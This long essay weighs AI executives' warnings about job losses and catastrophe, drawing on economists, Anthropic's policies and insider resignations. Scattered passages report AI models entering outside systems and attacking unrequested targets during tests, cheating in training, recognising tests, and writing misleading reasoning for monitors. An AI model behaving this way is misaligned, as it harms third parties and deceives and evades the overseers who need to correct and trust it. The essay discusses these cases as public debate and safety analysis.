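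| Elasticity | Reviews ordered | Clients' total spending | Lawyers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1,260 | $0.4 million | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | about 3,160 | $0.9 million | 1.6 |
| 1 | 10,000 | $3 million | 5 |
| 1.5 | about 31,600 | $9.5 million | 16 |

Optimists often cite the Jevons effect, in which total demand for something rises because it has become cheaper or more efficient to use. It is named after William Stanley Jevons, a Victorian economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. The effect does not guarantee anyone's job. At an elasticity of 0.5, demand for reviews more than triples, but two-thirds of the lawyers still have nothing to do. Cheaper work creates more work for the people who do it only if the elasticity is above 1.

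Demand must be more sensitive to price if clients do not get the whole saving. If the firms charge $600 a review, to cover the AI supplier's fees and some extra profit, five lawyers still need 10,000 reviews to fill their time, but clients would have to spend $6 million a year, twice what they used to. The elasticity would then have to be about 1.4.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, use farming to show what happens when demand barely responds to price. People can eat only so much, and they note that even a 25% rise in calories led to an obesity epidemic. So once machines made food cheap to produce, most farm labour was unnecessary. They expect demand for software to behave very differently, because the amount of software in the world has grown a millionfold and a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code. Law is harder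 to classify. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan pointed out that AI makes it easier to file lawsuits and so creates work for lawyers, but he did not estimate how much. Demand for tax returns is more like demand for food, since a household needs only one a year however cheap they become.

Clients who spend less on lawyers can spend the difference on something else, which employs other people. In the example, clients who order no more reviews than before save $2.7 million a year. This is the better defence of Huang's claim about total employment, though a lawyer who cannot do the new work gains little.

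All of this assumes that the last hour still needs a person. If AI does that hour too, ten million reviews will provide no jobs, however much demand has grown. In economists' terms, the optimists' argument depends on AI being a poor substitute for the whole worker, even when it is an excellent substitute for parts of the work. History mostly supports them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that automation eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, that of elevator operator. Others, such as telegraph operator, disappeared because a new technology removed the need for the service.

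### The last tenth of a job

The lawyer in the example now spends all day on what used to be a tenth of the job, as farm workers did for a time in Amodei's account. That tenth probably consists of working out what the client needs, checking the AI's work and taking responsibility for the result.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe office work of this kind as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. For a software engineer, executing means writing the code, while delivering includes testing it, maintaining it and being accountable for it. They argue that AI has shrunk the middle layer and left the other two largely unchanged. In earlier studies they cite, developers spent from 9% to 61% of their time on coding. Narayanan puts execution at about a third of the work. If so, a tool that did all of it instantly would cut a 30-hour project to 20 hours,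 so a team could finish at most one and a half times as many projects. That fits a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases.

The remaining layers can also grow. In another dataset of programmers' sessions with coding agents, only 44% of the agents' code survived into the programmers' final work. Code that people accepted with little supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code that people wrote alone. The programmers volunteered their records, so the figures may not be typical, but they suggest why supervising an agent takes up so much of the day. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

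Amodei would reply that developers find AI's weak spots and train them away, so the last tenth keeps shrinking. Narayanan and Kapoor answer first that once AI can make a decision well, all competitors can use it to make that decision equally well, so they compete on harder decisions that still need people. Their second answer is that even if AI became technically able to do everything, laws and professional norms could require a person to be accountable. That describes a choice society could make, but it is weaker as a forecast of employment, because a law requiring a human signature would not stop a firm from hiring one person to sign for the work of fifty.

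### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sets out the fuller theory behind these arguments. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. The word does not mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

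They treat inventing better AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products as separate stages, and expect each to move at its own pace. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan added a last and slowest stage, in which organizations restructure themselves around the technology. He thinks this takes decades and has barely begun even in software. He compares it to the electrification of factories. Owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners realized that electricity could carry power to any point on the factory floor and changed their buildings, training and hiring accordingly.

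Unreliability also slows adoption. An agent that scores 70% on a test might do the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, so an employer can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail at random on any task three times in ten, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan's team found that the usual tests do not distinguish between these cases. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that for now an agent can have any two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling high-stakes tasks.

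Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same slowness to protect against catastrophe. If organizations hand over control gradually, they can notice failures and respond, and a growing share of people's work will be controlling AI. Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence, as usually imagined, as an incoherent idea. They also think drastic measures to prevent it would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They presented their account as the median outcome and gave no probabilities.

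Yann LeCun, another sceptic, argues that every technical breakthrough has produced countermeasures, and that people will have their own AI assistants to block manipulation by hostile AI, much as a filter blocks spam. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) describes his argument as part of a study that used language models to break down arguments from hundreds of podcast conversations. The study found that optimists and pessimists about extinction rarely disagree about present facts. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, differ mainly over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) traces the fear of superintelligence to the science fiction of the 1990s. That origin may explain the fear's appeal, but it does not show that the fear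 is mistaken.

Huang is more categorical. In September 2026 he told CBS News that predictions of AI destroying humanity within a few years were irresponsible and unscientific, and he put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at "0%" (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*, 2026). That week he also dismissed Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of societal collapse as "not grounded on science" (Scribner, *Enough predictions*, 2026). Hinton calls such figures a "wild guess". But if the evidence is too weak to support 10%, it is also too weak to support zero, which is a bolder claim. Huang also complains that such talk may scare young people away from college, but that has no bearing on whether the warnings are true.

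### The view against the events of 2026

By late 2026 AI agents could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the best public models completed half of the tasks that take people about 27 hours. This rules out any version of the sceptical view that depends on AI being weak, but Narayanan and Kapoor's version never depended on that. After a disappointing OpenAI model won some readers over to their thesis, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* told those readers that they had possibly misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive model does not refute the thesis.

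A success rate of one half is also consistent with their point about reliability, because a manager who does not know which half will fail has to check everything. The point is weaker where checking is easy. In much software work, a program can test the agent's answer automatically, so the firm can let the agent try again until it passes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that progress on easily checked tasks has been rapid, but see a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Results of this kind go out of date quickly, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

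The incidents of the same year, in which several companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests, are harder to reconcile with this view. Slow adoption did not protect the organizations whose systems were entered, because they had not chosen to use the models, which the developers themselves were running. The argument that people will hand over control gradually therefore does not apply to cases where a model takes some control during a test.

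Huang replied with an engineering argument. He has long compared AI to cars, which became safer as they improved, and in late September Nvidia released software for containing AI agents. One part isolates an agent from files, networks and passwords that it does not need. Another runs on separate hardware, monitors the agent and can shut it off within milliseconds if it tries to leave. Hong reports that an Nvidia executive said the system could have stopped the best-known of the breaches. The executive may well be right, but Nvidia supplies the system and was judging it against a known attack. A more capable model might find a way around it that the designers had not thought of.

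Kapoor and Narayanan took the incidents more seriously. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they propose a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers. Many of the safety researchers regard the incidents mainly as a crisis of alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals people intend. By November, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani were arguing for many kinds of defence, including alignment, with the most emphasis on society's resilience. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want safety to depend on every model behaving well.

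This is a reasonable answer, and it shows how far the position has moved. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping control of AI would not require "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs", while in 2026 Kapoor and colleagues wrote that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change". The two statements are compatible, because Narayanan and Kapoor were mainly rejecting measures aimed at superintelligence, but anyone reassured by the first essay should find the later one less reassuring.

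The incidents so far are consistent with both views. People discovered the breaches and could repair the damage, as one would expect if AI is a normal technology that sometimes fails, but pessimists never claimed that the early failures would be the fatal ones.

Narayanan himself said in his talk that the theory holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. He doubts that even this would suddenly put everyone out of work, because clinical trials, regulation and reorganizing firms would take as long as before. That is a strong argument about jobs but a much weaker one about catastrophe, because a model that can break into other people's computers can do so whether or not they have adopted it.

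## The view that both warnings are sincere and follow from one forecast

Amodei told Axios in the May 2025 interview about job losses that he warns people because AI producers "have a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". The reporters added that other leading AI executives had told them privately that they shared the concern. In two 2026 essays, Amodei made the fullest case that both warnings are honest. He derives the danger and the job losses from one forecast of what AI will soon be able to do.

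### "Policy on the AI Exponential"

Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, two days after Anthropic released Fable 5. In it, he explains why he had asked governments for so little until then. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 most people saw AI as another consumer app. Even those who expected great dangers did not know what form they would take, so early rules might have missed the real ones. Anthropic therefore backed laws that mainly require developers to disclose their safety tests and serious incidents. Amodei thinks the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview ended that period. He expects biological risks next, and serious risks from AI acting on its own perhaps soon after.

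Amodei now wants binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to let a qualified outsider test it for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. He adds that the most powerful systems may one day be more like nuclear material than airliners, and may then need harsher rules.

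He connects this to work by arguing that if AI can do most mental tasks far better than people, it could make the economy grow extremely fast and, for the same reason, replace workers more widely than earlier machines did. He says he warned about jobs so that governments and companies could adapt, "not because I am trying to be a 'prophet of doom'". He calls lasting job loss "undesirable and dangerous" but thinks it may be intrinsic to a technology that reproduces human thinking so broadly.

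Amodei also rejects the view, which he says is popular in the industry, that AI needs "better marketing". He writes that people worry because the risks are real. If others in the industry do see public fear as a marketing problem, they are unlikely to be spreading it to promote AI.

### Anthropic's plans for unemployment

With the essay, Anthropic (2026) released an *Economic Policy Framework* for the United States, which proposes different policies for three levels of unemployment. Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the framework and the testing proposal, but did not say how much.

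| Unemployment | What Anthropic thinks life would be like | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | The headline figure looks normal, but skills lose value faster than workers can adapt | Investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies; insurance for people who take lower-paid jobs; tax credits for firms that retrain and keep staff |
| About 10% | Job searches last years and familiar careers close | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically; monthly payments for people whose benefits run out; rules and incentives to slow displacement |
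| Above historical peaks | Record output alongside record unemployment | Long-term income support; new taxes, possibly including one on AI use; perhaps a universal basic income; more public jobs in care and community work |

Anthropic does not specify which peaks it means. The official American unemployment rate reached nearly 15% in April 2020, and economists estimate about 25% for 1933. Amodei's 2025 forecast of 10–20% would start in the middle row of the table and might reach the last. The framework is more cautious than his forecast. Anthropic gives no probability for any of the three levels, says it cannot tell how much displacement AI will cause, and plans only for AI that already exists or will arrive within about a year.

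It also distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in demand for human labour, because some remedies for the first would make the second worse. For example, a tax credit for keeping staff helps a firm through two bad years, but if the work never comes back, it ties people's income to jobs the economy no longer needs.

Anthropic says it would support rules on the pace of displacement once unemployment reached about 10%. It says the rules would have to apply to every company, since "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market". That is probably true, but it means Anthropic is not offering to slow down alone. Amodei writes in the June essay that the company "always does as much as it can" to help customers find new work for their existing staff. Outsiders cannot check that, and in January he was more open about having to serve customers who want to cut costs.

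### From ability to job losses and danger

Amodei's argument can be put in three steps:

1. Within a few years AI will match or surpass people at most mental work and will be able to act alone for days at a time.
2. Such AI is valuable because it can do work that employers now pay people to do, so many of those people will lose their jobs.
3. The same ability and independence would let AI, or a person using it, do enormous harm.

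Amodei bases his forecast of what AI will be able to do mainly on the scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. He says these laws have held for over a decade. He writes that four years earlier models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, but that they now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. He thinks another year or two at that rate would probably be enough to reach the abilities he forecasts. The record is impressive, but improvement in general ability does not show when AI will be good enough for a particular job, and code is easier to check than most office work.

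Even if AI can do a job, workers will lose their jobs only if employers adopt it and it costs less than they do, including the cost of supervision and mistakes. Demand for the work must also grow too slowly to keep everyone busy. Amodei admits that some companies will take years to adopt AI, but expects start-ups to help them or put them out of business. Fortune (2026) reported that in May he discussed the Jevons effect, in which greater efficiency increases demand, but warned that AI "is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and could cause a big disruption.

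The speed of the change is a good reason to expect a painful few years, but not permanent unemployment. Amodei concedes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a fast change does not stop the labour market from recovering eventually. His case for lasting job loss depends on the breadth of AI's abilities, which would let it take the new jobs as well as the old ones.

Economists answer even that with the principle of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system can write 1,000 reports or conduct 500 interviews in an hour, and a person can do one of either. The AI is better at both, but it gives up two reports for each interview it conducts, while the person gives up only one. So it makes sense for the AI to write reports and the person to conduct interviews, which means the person still has work.

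Amodei replies that the principle breaks down when AI is thousands of times more productive. In the example, the AI could do the person's hour of interviewing in about seven seconds, so nobody would pay more for that hour than seven seconds of AI time costs. If computing is cheap, the wage is tiny, and the trouble of hiring someone may outweigh the value of the work. If computing is scarce and expensive, the wage could be decent. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that people have something useful to do, but not that they can live on the pay.

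The third step, from ability to danger, has two versions, one of which is misuse. Amodei argues that people with the skill to release a plague usually have careers and a lot to lose, while people who want to kill at random usually lack the skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in 1995 but failed in its attempts to make biological weapons. A model that could guide such a group through each stage over several months might supply the skill it lacked. That would end in catastrophe only if the developer's filters failed, the group succeeded at the physical work, and the authorities didn't stop it in time.

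The other version is loss of control. Amodei argues that models already behave in strange ways nobody intended, that some of this behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that the harm grows with the model's ability. He rejects both the view that AI cannot rebel because developers train it to obey and the view that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. In one case, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in real training environments where cheating was possible. After cheating, the model behaved destructively in other ways too. Pre-release tests may miss such problems, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognize that it was being tested.

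This is the weakest step in the argument. Amodei does not estimate what fraction of the strange behaviour would be dangerous, and a model that cheats in training is very far from one that threatens civilization. He needs only a "measurable probability" to justify precautions, and the evidence is good enough for that, but it does not support a figure as precise as his 25%.

### Whether the two beliefs are consistent

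The two outcomes share a cause, but each also needs something that the other does not. Mass job losses would require many thousands of employers to adopt AI. A catastrophe might need only one terrorist group or one model that escapes control, so it could happen while most law firms were still running trials. AI that followed every instruction and was closely guarded could still put half of all junior analysts out of work.

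Some invented figures make the relationship clearer. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that AI able to do most mental work will exist by 2030. If it does, they expect mass job losses with a probability of 60% and a catastrophe with a probability of 25%, and think that neither makes the other more or less likely. If it does not, they expect neither. Their overall estimates are then 48% for job losses (0.8 × 0.6) and 20% for catastrophe (0.8 × 0.25), divided as follows:

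| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Mass job losses** | 12% | 36% |
| **No mass job losses** | 8% | 44% |

All four outcomes are possible, so neither belief entails the other, but both depend on the forecast of ability. If this person halved that forecast to 40%, both estimates would also halve, to 24% and 10%. Someone who is wrong about how fast AI is improving will therefore be wrong about both dangers, and the two warnings should not count as separate reasons for alarm. Job losses would be weak evidence of a coming catastrophe. They would prove that the AI had arrived, but that would raise this person's estimate of catastrophe only from 20% to 25%.

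Employers will hand work over only to AI that they trust, but a model could follow instructions on nearly every ordinary day and still fail disastrously in a rare situation that nobody had tested. The job forecast can therefore be consistent with the fear that AI will disobey. Of Amodei's fears, misuse fits the forecast best, because a terrorist would also want capable AI that follows instructions.

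The warnings may also concern different dates and levels of ability. Amodei expects AI to surpass everyone before it has finished disrupting entry-level jobs, because companies adopt it slowly. But a junior analyst's job requires much less ability than designing a pathogen or outwitting the engineers who monitor a model, so some job losses could come first. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release. Two months later, the strongest American evidence in Anthropic's framework was weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

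So Amodei can believe both things without contradicting himself. Whether he should be building the technology is a separate question, and his answer is that others would build it nearly as fast if Anthropic stopped.

### Early warnings and offers to pay

The best evidence that the executives are sincere is what they said before they had anything to sell. Altman wrote his 2015 blog post about humans disappearing before OpenAI was founded, and the company published its Charter, with its goal of machines that outperform people at most paid work, before it had a language model on the market. This evidence is stronger for Altman than for Amodei, whose early public warnings, at least in the GPT-2 announcement, were about spam and fake news. Even the early statements may have had a commercial motive, since a founder without customers still has to attract investors and staff.

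Supporters of the companies also point to proposals that would cost them money. The best known is Amodei's "token tax" of about 3% on revenue from AI use. Axios wrote that it could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as he expects. In January, Amodei imagined AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps the firms that build on their products taking in about $3 trillion a year. A 3% tax on that would raise $90 billion a year and take about 22 years to reach $2 trillion.

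If American unemployment rose from 5% to 10%, about 8.5 million more people would be out of work. A tax of $90 billion would give each of them about $10,600 a year if the United States could collect all of it, which would help but would not replace an office salary. At 20% unemployment, the figure would be about $3,500.

An offer is good evidence of sincerity when an insincere person would lose too much by making it, but Anthropic has had little to lose so far by offering to accept a tax on AI use. Its rivals would pay the tax too, and customers would probably bear part of it through higher prices. Amodei also gives a selfish reason for supporting taxes of this general kind, telling billionaires that if they oppose a good version they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". By June 2026, the tax had become one of several possible policies for the worst scenario, and Anthropic wrote that it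 was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case, though it does say it is willing to pay its fair share. Someone who only wanted to sell AI would have had little reason to bring up a tax on it, but the evidence would be much stronger if Anthropic were campaigning for one.

Anthropic's co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they keep the pledge, they have much less to gain personally from exaggerating what AI can do, though the remaining fifth would still be a fortune. In the January essay, Amodei writes that many people had told him to stop criticizing government policy, and that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year he ignored their advice. He meant this to encourage other companies, but it also suggests that speaking out had done him and the business very little harm up to then.

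### The dispute with the Pentagon

A month later, Anthropic risked losing Pentagon contracts over limits on the use of its models. The Pentagon had told AI suppliers that it would contract only with companies that permitted "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" give way. He already knew that the Pentagon was threatening to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American company.

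The Pentagon carried out the threat. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes a court filing in which Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, warned that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Rao said hundreds of millions were at risk from defence work alone. Anthropic is suing, so it has a reason to emphasize the damage, but even hundreds of millions is a lot to lose over two contract clauses.

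The courts have disagreed about the government's motive. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports that in August, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticizing them. A month later, a different court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

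The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will accept a large loss for something it says it believes, which counts against the idea that its leaders say whatever brings in money. But it provides very little evidence about extinction or jobs. In a follow-up statement, Anthropic wrote that its "only concerns" were the two exceptions. Amodei objected to the surveillance because it threatens liberty, and to the weapons because today's AI is too unreliable and lacks proper oversight. He also wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. Someone could agree with all of this and still think that AI will never threaten humanity and that office jobs are safe.

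OpenAI's conduct suggests the same conclusion. Altman had signed the same statement on extinction as Amodei, but OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. The closest connection to catastrophe is Amodei's separate fear that a government could use AI surveillance and drone armies to seize permanent power.

Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes a second conflict with the government in June, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the day after Amodei published his policy essay. Anthropic did not choose this loss, so it is not evidence of sincerity in the way the February refusal is. A better example is in Amodei's statement in the Pentagon dispute, where he wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million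 dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That sacrifice fits his fear of AI in the hands of dictators, but again has no bearing on jobs.

### Sincere people can be biased

Axios describes a typical Anthropic employee who watches AI improve all day and spends nights and weekends discussing with other enthusiasts whether it will cure cancer or destroy humankind. This is a good reason to think such people are sincere, but working in that environment can also make them overconfident, because people who think AI is overrated are less likely to take the job and would have few allies in the office. Quartz remarked that Amodei had delivered his January warning "from a podium built out of venture capital". Even if he is sincere, he has a financial incentive to believe that AI will be enormously powerful.

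The direction of the bias is harder to determine. People who build AI may overestimate its abilities, which would inflate both warnings. But they also have to justify their work to themselves, which gives them a reason to believe things will probably turn out well. Bias might therefore have made Amodei's 25% estimate of the chance of catastrophe too high or too low.

His position also lets him see new models before the public does, so his opinion of what AI can do deserves attention. He has no similar advantage in judging how quickly an insurance company will reorganize its claims department, or whether demand for legal advice will grow. In the January essay he complains that people who don't build AI every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat theories of its behaviour turn out wrong. Economists could make a similar complaint about AI developers who predict the labour market.

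## The view that the danger is real and the companies should stop

Some critics take the executives at their word and judge them more harshly for it. In their view, an executive who believes that AI may kill everyone and keeps building it is risking the lives of people who never agreed to the risk, which is worse than dishonestly exaggerating a danger to sell software. In September 2026 that charge came from inside Anthropic.

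### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, aged 27, and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was behaving responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said executives admitted their fear in private but chose sensible-sounding words for the press.

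Coxon also tried to explain why people who are frightened of AI keep building it. He wrote that many at OpenAI have not really absorbed what is at stake, while people at Anthropic have, but trust nobody else to act responsibly and so think "they must do it themselves". He called this a "hubristic gamble" that should not start in a private company's office chat. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it is under, but did not call it fake.

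The first post had 169 million views within five days. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, reports that a similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 had reached 6 million. The blogger attributes the difference to agreement from people who still worked at the companies. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. According to paddo, two more Anthropic researchers called Coxon's description "broadly accurate", and Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

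Sceptics pointed out that Coxon had only recently joined Anthropic. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who put Coxon's time there at six weeks, while Axios put it at four months. The Wall Street Journal had also published an interview 18 minutes before the first post, so Coxon had clearly planned the publicity. Neither point matters much after Hubinger's reply, because Hubinger runs the work that Coxon found inadequate.

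Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public takes figures like Hubinger's 10% for expert estimates, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. This is a good reason not to treat the 10% as a measurement, but it does not answer the moral charge, which concerns how people should behave if they believe the figure themselves.

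The doubts remained in November. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models were difficult or even impossible to contain in tests. By then, an unreleased version of Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for more than 150 years.

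Mills describes two technical reasons for the fear. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and a more capable model finds more ways to cheat. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced models write less of it down and sometimes produce a misleading version for whoever is monitoring them. Some sources thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first. The sources are anonymous and "many" is not a count, so it is impossible to tell how common the view is. Still, neither company denied in its reply that employees held it.

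### The case for halting development

Nate Soares wants everyone to stop developing more powerful AI. He wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, rather than by writing goals into it, and they cannot read from those numbers what it will do in circumstances it wasn't trained on. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that people will notice and correct strange aims in a weak model, but that a model much cleverer than its developers could behave well until they could no longer stop it, and they would not get a second attempt.

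Ethics Unwrapped, a project at the University of Texas, summarizes the pair as concluding that we don't really know how to align advanced AI with human interests. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, therefore thinks that if anyone uses methods like today's to build AI smarter than people, everyone will most likely die, almost regardless of how careful the builder is. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, calls for the ban that this argument implies.

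The summer's hacking incidents support the first half of the argument, since OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. They give little support to the second half, because people noticed and regained control. So the evidence does not justify Soares's near-certainty, but the case for stopping doesn't depend on it. Soares says a weaker claim has become mainstream among AI researchers, that there is at least a 10% chance of extinction if companies rush. No government would license a power station with a 10% chance of killing about 8 billion people, which amounts to 800 million expected deaths.

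The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone making something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue.

### What a company owes the workers it expects to displace

The same complaint applies to jobs. If Amodei is right, a trainee paralegal has at most five years to prepare, and he says AI may also be good at whatever the trainee retrains for. A warning does little to help someone in that position, particularly when it comes from a company selling the AI that would replace them.

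Unions have mostly made their demands of employers, who decide whether to replace workers. After its 2023 strike, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that bars Hollywood studios from making writers use AI. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, reached an agreement directly with a developer in December 2023. Microsoft promised to keep labour leaders informed about where AI was heading and to take workers' views into account in developing it. Both deals go further than a warning by giving workers some influence over decisions. But the Microsoft agreement neither limits what the company sells nor compensates anyone who loses a job.

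A developer can reply that it does not lay anyone off itself, and that the inventors of the spreadsheet owed bookkeepers nothing. But those inventors did not expect unemployment of 10–20%. A company should not owe more because it was honest about its forecast, since that would encourage companies to keep quiet. A better basis for a duty to displaced workers is that the harm is foreseeable and the company profits from it, which applies equally to a rival that expects the same job losses and says nothing.

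One way to pay would be a voluntary version of Amodei's "token tax", with a company giving 3% of its revenue. Anthropic has instead waited for a government to impose such a tax on everyone. If a company took in $50 billion a year (an invented figure), 3% would come to $1.5 billion, or $15,000 each for 100,000 people. Its rivals would gain a small price advantage, which would hurt the company but hardly ruin it.

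### The argument that others would build it anyway

The companies' main defence is that the technology will arrive whether or not they take part. Anthropic has called its position "a calculated bet", in a statement that Lawfare quotes. The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. Stanciuc describes the people involved as trapped rather than hypocritical, because each believes that stopping alone would give the lead to whoever worries least.

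In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says he wants to set an example that competitors have to follow, which he calls a race to the top. He denies that the aim is to finish a safe system before someone else finishes a dangerous one. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

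The defence requires that a careful company remove more risk than it adds by joining the race. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the company stays out. If it joins, its research and example make every developer safer, which lowers the chance by 4 percentage points. But its rivals also hurry to beat it and spend less time on safety, which adds risk.

| Risk added because rivals hurry | Total risk with the company | Effect of taking part |
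|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 18% | 2 points safer |
| 4 points | 20% | none |
| 6 points | 22% | 2 points more dangerous |

The defence succeeds in the first row and fails in the last. The total risk is frightening in both, so an estimate of it like Hubinger's is not enough to decide whether Anthropic should exist. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 18% can consistently work there if it would be 20% without the company, but should leave if the chance is only 3% and would otherwise be 2%.

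The table assumes that rivals carry on if the company stops. Suppose instead that stopping has a probability *p* of bringing about a general pause that lowers the risk to 5%, and that the risk otherwise stays at 20%. The expected risk from stopping is then 20 − 15*p* percent, which is lower than the 18% in the first row once *p* is above about 13%. So even a company that does make the race safer should stop if it has roughly a one-in-seven chance of persuading everyone else to stop.

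Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, but there is some evidence about each effect. In September 2023 the company published a policy that ties its safeguards to its models' abilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. This fits the race to the top, although publishing a framework does not necessarily lower risk. The evidence would be stronger if rivals had delayed a product or given up revenue to match Anthropic. The harm depends on whether they released products earlier or cut testing short because of something Anthropic had launched. Their internal planning documents would probably show this, and an outside evaluator with access could check.

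History partly supports the critics. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control the technology, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they did not trust its leaders with it. Both groups thought they would be the careful ones, but both added a competitor. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. That defence was stronger when Anthropic was behind, because a trailing company gives its rivals little reason to hurry. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race by September 2026.

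Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a different objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He asks people to judge a plan by what would happen if everyone followed it. Any developer can reason that because AI is dangerous and its rivals are less responsible, it should build the technology first. If five developers reason this way, they end up racing one another, and they cannot all be more careful than average.

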